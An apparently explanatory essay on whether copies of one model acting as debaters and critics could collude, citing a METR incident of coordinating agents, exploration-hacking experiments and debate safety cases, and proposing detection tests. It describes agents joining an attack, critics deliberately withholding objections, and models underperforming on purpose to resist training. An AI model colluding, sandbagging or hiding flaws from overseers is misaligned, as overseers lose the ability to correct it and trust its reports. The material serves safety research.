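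METR also observed the agents understanding messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests that they may have shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two groups independently had the idea of a message board. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started using a different one about five hours earlier. This is consistent with copies arriving at the same arrangement without agreeing on it, though agents that aren't copies might also do so if they had the same tools and the same problem.

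The agents coordinated mostly through explicit messages. They assigned work, asked for help, and developed rules for stopping or vetoing actions, but still duplicated effort and came into conflict. Because the group needed tens of thousands of messages to work together, it is poor evidence that copies can settle on a policy without communicating. However, colluding critics in a debate would have a simpler task, since they would only have to leave something out.

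The agents' motives are uncertain too. METR reports that they joined the attack because they thought the research would be useful to them and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent could act on either reason without assuming that its own choice determines what its copies do. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases during training. OpenAI says it keeps agents apart in most training and evaluation settings, but in a fraction of samples it lets them delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. The inclination to help may therefore be a habit learned from cooperative tasks, and nobody knows whether it would persist in a model trained to win debates.

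Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. But METR's transcripts cover only agents that had found the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The figure therefore shows how readily agents followed once they were in the group, not how many would have sought one out.

The investigation provides weak evidence about how copies behave as judges. There was so much text that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although instances of that model had taken part in the incident. The analysing agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made the action sound too serious. METR noticed no lies but could not rule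 out that the model was deliberately misleading them. Most of the agents under review were instances of the other model, and METR did not compare the analyses with those of an unrelated reviewer, so the leniency may be a general weakness of models that read long transcripts.

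## What training does to collusion, and how to test for it

A critic that stays silent about a flaw scores lower, whatever the reason for its silence, and reinforcement learning makes low-scoring behaviour rarer. In the invented example, a flawed step got a share r = 0.75 of the votes if the critic said nothing and r = 0.25 if it objected. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of this step and two of them name the flaw. Those two earn 0.75 each and the other six earn 0.25 each, so the average is 0.375. Many training algorithms reinforce a text according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Each objection is 0.375 above the average and each silence is 0.125 below it, so the model becomes more likely to object.

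The weight λ that a copy gives to its hidden aim can affect which critiques it writes, but the algorithm updates the parameters using only the votes. So even a critic with λ = 5, which should stay silent under any decision theory, becomes more likely to object again each time it happens to object.

Twin reasoning makes no difference either. It compares every copy staying silent with every copy speaking, whereas the algorithm compares different critiques of the same step. When a critic's silence benefits the proposer, that gain reinforces only what the proposer wrote, not the critic's choice to stay silent.

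### Which score each text gets

This pressure exists only if the developer credits each text with the score of the role that wrote it. Let a be the proposer's text and b the critic's reply, and let π(a) and π(b | a) be the probabilities that the model writes them. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. The expected update is then

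E[r ∇log π(a) + (1 − r) ∇log π(b | a)].

The π(a) term makes the model better at winning votes for a step, and the π(b | a) term makes it better at taking votes away. Training gives the two roles opposing goals, even though they share every parameter.

Now suppose the developer treats the whole transcript as one text and credits it with the sum of both scores. Since r + (1 − r) = 1, the expected update is

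E[∇log π(a, b)] = Σ π(a, b) ∇log π(a, b) = Σ ∇π(a, b) = ∇ Σ π(a, b) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible transcripts always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't alter the total. Training would therefore teach the debaters nothing on average, and a silent critic would stay silent. If the algorithm also subtracts the average reward, every update is zero.

Adding the agent's reward would be worse, because the three roles' rewards would then sum to 1 + r. The constant 1 again contributes nothing to the gradient, which leaves ∇E[r]. Every role, including the critic, would learn to get the step approved. A developer could produce collusion this way even in a model with no hidden aim.

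Sharing only part of the reward weakens the pressure to collude. If the critic's text gets its own score plus a fraction w of the 2r that the agent and the proposer earn together, its credit is 1 − (1 − 2w)r. At w = 0.25, the critic has half the usual incentive to object, and at w = 0.5 it has none. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem because each of their updates credited a single turn with the reward of the player who wrote it.

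### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In the experiment closest to a test of this argument, Kenton and colleagues prompted both players to work against the judge. Alice had to solve the problem correctly in private, then write a solution with one subtle error that changed the final answer. Bob had to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, either by inventing a fatal flaw if Alice's solution was correct or by defending it and dismissing the real errors if it was wrong. When Alice wrote a wrong solution and Bob defended it, the pair did what colluding copies would do.

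This run used the weakened judge, which couldn't reason before giving its verdict. Accuracy started much lower than usual but peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debate with the same judge, though the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Early in training, Alice made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to give a wrong answer, while Bob missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. Later, Alice solved problems as she did without the prompt, but Bob still made up arithmetic errors that the judge accepted.

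Bob's instructions conflicted with its reward only when Alice was wrong. Defending a wrong solution lowers Bob's score, but inventing a flaw in a correct one can raise it. The misbehaviour that Kenton and colleagues describe late in training is the kind the reward encouraged, as one would expect if training reduces Bob's silence about errors only where that silence lowers its score. The same training can leave a critic that no longer colludes but is still dishonest.

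The recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence about Bob than it may seem, because Alice also abandoned her instructions when she trained without a critic, after about 20% of training with the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. Bob's behaviour in the ordinary runs is more informative. Its concessions were frequent early on and then became rare. Training therefore removed Bob's habit of conceding, though honest concessions disappeared along with unhelpful ones.

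A prompt is also a poor substitute for an aim a model has learned. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misbehaviour to later work. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) prompted the open model Qwen3-14B to do badly at writing code for graphics processors, then rewarded it for good code. Its normal performance returned within 100 training steps. A version they had first trained to underperform stayed well below that level for over 500 steps.

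### Silence without exceptions

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an objection only if a critic makes it. If none of the eight critiques of the flawed step contains an objection, each receives a reward of 0.25, and there is no better critique to reinforce. The judge's votes may vary by chance, but this doesn't push the critic towards objecting. A critic that withholds objections to keep training from reinforcing them is exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues define as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the result.

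The silence doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be the probability that the critic objects, so its expected score is 0.25 + 0.5q. In a simple model where q = 1/(1 + e^−x) and training adjusts x, the push towards objecting is

0.5 × q(1 − q).

The correction per attempt is 0.125 for a critic that objects half the time and about 0.00005 for one that objects once in 10,000 attempts. The critic that rarely objects needs the most correction but gets 2,500 times less.

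Debating every step gives such a critic many chances to break its silence. With q = 0.0001, a group of eight critiques contains at least one objection about 0.08% of the time. Over a million flawed steps, training would reinforce objecting in about 800 groups. But a colluding critic would stay silent only on steps that serve its aim and would object to ordinary mistakes. If only 1,000 of the million flawed steps served that aim, the expected number of groups in which it broke its silence would be 0.8.

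An earlier post, *a conceptual framework for exploration hacking*, lists this threat to debate as an open problem. Misaligned models could collude to avoid valid counterarguments to dangerous claims, so training would never reinforce those counterarguments. According to the post, a model can succeed only if it knows that it is in training and how its outputs shape its later behaviour. It must also tend to reason strategically about that influence, be able to find a workable plan, and keep acting on the plan while its parameters change.

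Jang and colleagues tested the last of these requirements with models they had trained to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one model learned to choose any wrong answer and another learned to choose the shortest answer. The researchers then rewarded both for correct answers. The first model's accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%, while the second model's stayed flat, even though it had followed its rule 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. A fixed rule leads to more uniform rewards, so the model has fewer differences to learn from. A critic that stays silent about flaws can write "I found no flaw" every time, which is about as uniform as a strategy can be.

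But partial credit made resistance harder. In coding tasks with several tests per problem, some attempts passed more tests than others, so training could reinforce the better ones. A judge's vote share also allows partial credit. A critic that only hints at a flaw may win one more vote than a silent one, and training would then favour stronger hints. Nobody has tested whether this would be enough to make a silent critic speak up.

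A colluding critic also has to be selective, and Jang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to be. They taught Qwen3-14B to write faulty code only when the program imported a software library used for safety tests. Its code passed about 65% of the test cases without the import and about 20% with it. In the most thoroughly trained version, rewarding correct code barely changed the pass rate with the import. In a biology task with a search tool, another model improved on ordinary questions but got worse on those marked as an evaluation, even though training rewarded correct answers to both.

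Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, quickly overcame this resistance. After ten steps, the biology model's accuracy on marked questions rose from 80% to 98%. The coding model needed about 100 steps. Supervised training doesn't depend on exploration, because the examples already contain the behaviour the model was avoiding.

Jang and colleagues tested whether models would do any of this without being taught. They gave 12 leading models virology questions, along with files about the models' supposed training and how their accuracy would affect deployment. A language model classified 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. When the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, such behaviour was rare unless the prompt also encouraged it. Many models reasoned about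 their training without acting on it. The resistance experiments used models with 14 billion parameters from a single family, so they show that resistance is possible but not how likely it is in a stronger model.

### Looking for reward that the critic gave up

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research in a sealed datacentre. While the agent works, step-level debates about its actions continue, on questions such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?", and the developer keeps retraining the agent on the results.

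Buhl and colleagues' argument requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy. They see exploration hacking as the main obstacle, so they ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. This is more manageable than proving that the copies share no hidden aim, because a developer can measure reward. However, nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees, which they call a major gap in their case.

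One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they take this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. The test also gives evidence about the critic, Bob, because he gains whatever Alice loses. Suppose Alice averages 0.60 before the extra training. If she still averages 0.58 afterwards, Bob has improved his score only slightly. If she falls to 0.35, Bob had been scoring well below what he could have.

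Neither result is conclusive. Alice's reward could fall because Bob learned to fool the judge, so the developer should run the test on steps with known labels and count only objections to real flaws. Her reward could also stay high because Bob is slow to learn how to persuade the judge, as he was when Kenton and colleagues trained him against a frozen Alice with the true answers.

Collusion creates a more basic problem for this test. If Bob never objects to a certain kind of step, the extra training has no such objections to reinforce, and a colluding pair passes. The developer therefore has to elicit these objections first, by giving Bob examples of them or by starting the extra training from a different model.

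Buhl and colleagues also propose estimating what score a critic should be able to earn. A developer could sample many critiques from a model it trusts and keep the best. If the best of 64 critiques from a weaker trusted model exposes 40% of a set of known flaws, and the copy exposes only 15%, the copy is doing worse than it should. This method can detect underperformance only below the level the trusted model can reach. Their other ideas include training a model to predict the returns to further exploration and examining the debater's internal workings.

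An exploration guarantee also doesn't help detect an omission that loses no reward. For example, the debater that Holland and colleagues describe picks the winning argument that best serves its hidden aim. Similarly, a critic loses no reward if it can win by naming a step's trivial flaw instead of its dangerous one. The agent should eventually learn to avoid the trivial flaw, and the critic would then have to name the dangerous one or lose reward. But new trivial flaws might keep appearing, which would let the critic leave out the dangerous one for a long time.

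A low overall error rate can be misleading, because colluding copies would concentrate their errors where they matter most. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten errors, so the developer has to argue that ten errors could not cause a disaster. Resetting the datacentre between runs is meant to stop errors from accumulating, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs might still coordinate because they come from the same underlying system.

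### Steps with known errors

The most practical way to get a critic to stop staying silent about errors is probably to train it on steps with known errors. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends doing this aggressively, with flaws that people inserted or found. In a debate about an agent's action, the examples should cover flaws in the other debater's argument as well as in the action. The developer can use supervised training to show the critic the right objection, so the critic doesn't have to produce it first.

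How much this helps depends on how far the lesson generalises. If learning to report one kind of flaw also makes the critic slightly more willing to report others, training can reinforce those objections too, and the effect could spread. A colluding model would then have to collude extremely reliably, because a few mistakes might undo its whole policy. Redwood Research describes earlier experiments in which demonstrations worked very well on models that hid their abilities unless given a password. But the evidence for a rapid spread was inconclusive, and those models probably didn't understand that they were hiding anything.

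People can't write example objections that no person could think of, so a capable critic might report every flaw a person could have planted and withhold only those it is sure are beyond human ability. It would still risk misjudging what people can find.

Developers can also use known errors to measure how often the critic misses errors. If it objects to all 300 errors in a random test set, its true miss rate on such errors is probably below 1%, since a critic that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The result is weak evidence about other kinds of errors, and a critic that can recognise planted errors could object to those and let others through. Using mistakes that agents made on their own and people later found would make the test harder to recognise.

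A developer who suspects the agent of having a particular aim can test for it by putting the same error in two contexts. Redwood Research suggests changing information that shouldn't matter to the task, for example by presenting safety research as capabilities research. In a step-level debate, the same bug could appear in software that sends invoices and in software that monitors the agent. The table gives invented detection rates for a copy of the agent and for a critic from another model family.

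| Critic | Bug in invoicing software | Same bug in monitoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 90% | 45% |
| Critic from another family | 85% | 80% |

If the copy couldn't recognise this kind of bug, it should miss it in both places. If monitoring software were much harder to check, the other critic's rate should fall sharply too. The pattern in the table would therefore suggest that the copy is choosing not to report some bugs, and asking it about the missed bugs in a separate session, outside the debate, would show whether it can find them. The main weakness of this test is that the developer has to guess which steps the copies would protect.

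Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest two further checks. In one, a separate model reliably distinguished models taught to underperform from models that were simply less able, even without seeing their reasoning. In the other, the researchers added random noise to the parameters they had changed when teaching the models to underperform. Noise normally makes a model worse, but a moderate amount briefly improved the code that the model had learned to get wrong. If small random changes made a critic report more known errors, the developer would have reason to suspect that the critic had been withholding them. Both methods may work less well on a model whose habit of silence is more deeply ingrained, or on one that doesn't write out its plan.

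### Outside critics, other judges and people

A critic from another model family is less likely to share the agent's aims, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. This result is too early to rule out outside critics, though it suggests that a developer would have to keep training the outside model. That model would need its own memory and might become much stronger or weaker than the agent.

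Allowing draws did not improve results in those runs, and it gives colluding copies an easy outcome to agree on, so a developer worried about collusion has little reason to allow them.

Using an outside critic as an auditor would be cheaper. It could examine a small sample of steps after the copies have debated them, and its findings would not count towards the reward, so the agent would have less opportunity to learn to evade it. The auditor's objections will waste people's time unless it meets the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues set for a critic: it must classify answers better than the judge, and someone must verify its claims.

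When the auditor finds a real flaw that the copy left out, the developer can add the objection to the copy's training examples. Redwood Research proposes a broader version, in which several different models attempt the same task and all of them train on the best attempt. Colluding models would then have to agree on exactly what to omit, and agree again whenever one of them failed to omit it. The drawbacks are that the developer must run several models and that the agent would gradually adapt to the auditor after all.

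Giving the proposer and the critic separate weights offers limited protection against collusion, because if both start from the same base model, they inherit any aim it already had. But separate weights make it easier to freeze one debater while training the other. This may justify using twice the memory for a test, but probably not for a whole training run if collusion is the only concern.

Replacing the copy that acts as judge with a different model addresses the risk that the copy would knowingly approve a flawed step. Buhl and colleagues similarly worry that a model that imitates human judges might collude with the system in training by deliberately misrepresenting the judges' views. They would try to show that the model isn't capable of such deception, but doubt that this will work for very capable models. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the copies' aim, but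 it may still fail to notice a flaw.

Human checks give the developer a verdict that doesn't come from a model, but random checks are likely to miss rare collusion. Suppose copies collude on 100 steps out of a million, and people check one step in 1,000. At half an hour per step, this takes 500 hours, and the chance that the sample includes any of the 100 is about 10%. It would be better to check steps that could do serious harm and that the critic didn't object to.

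People also have to recognise the flaw once they look at the step. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case to secure. They suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. Colluding debaters could misuse this right, so someone would have to review their blocks too. Showing people the outside critic's objections would help them find flaws, but their verdicts would then depend partly on another model.
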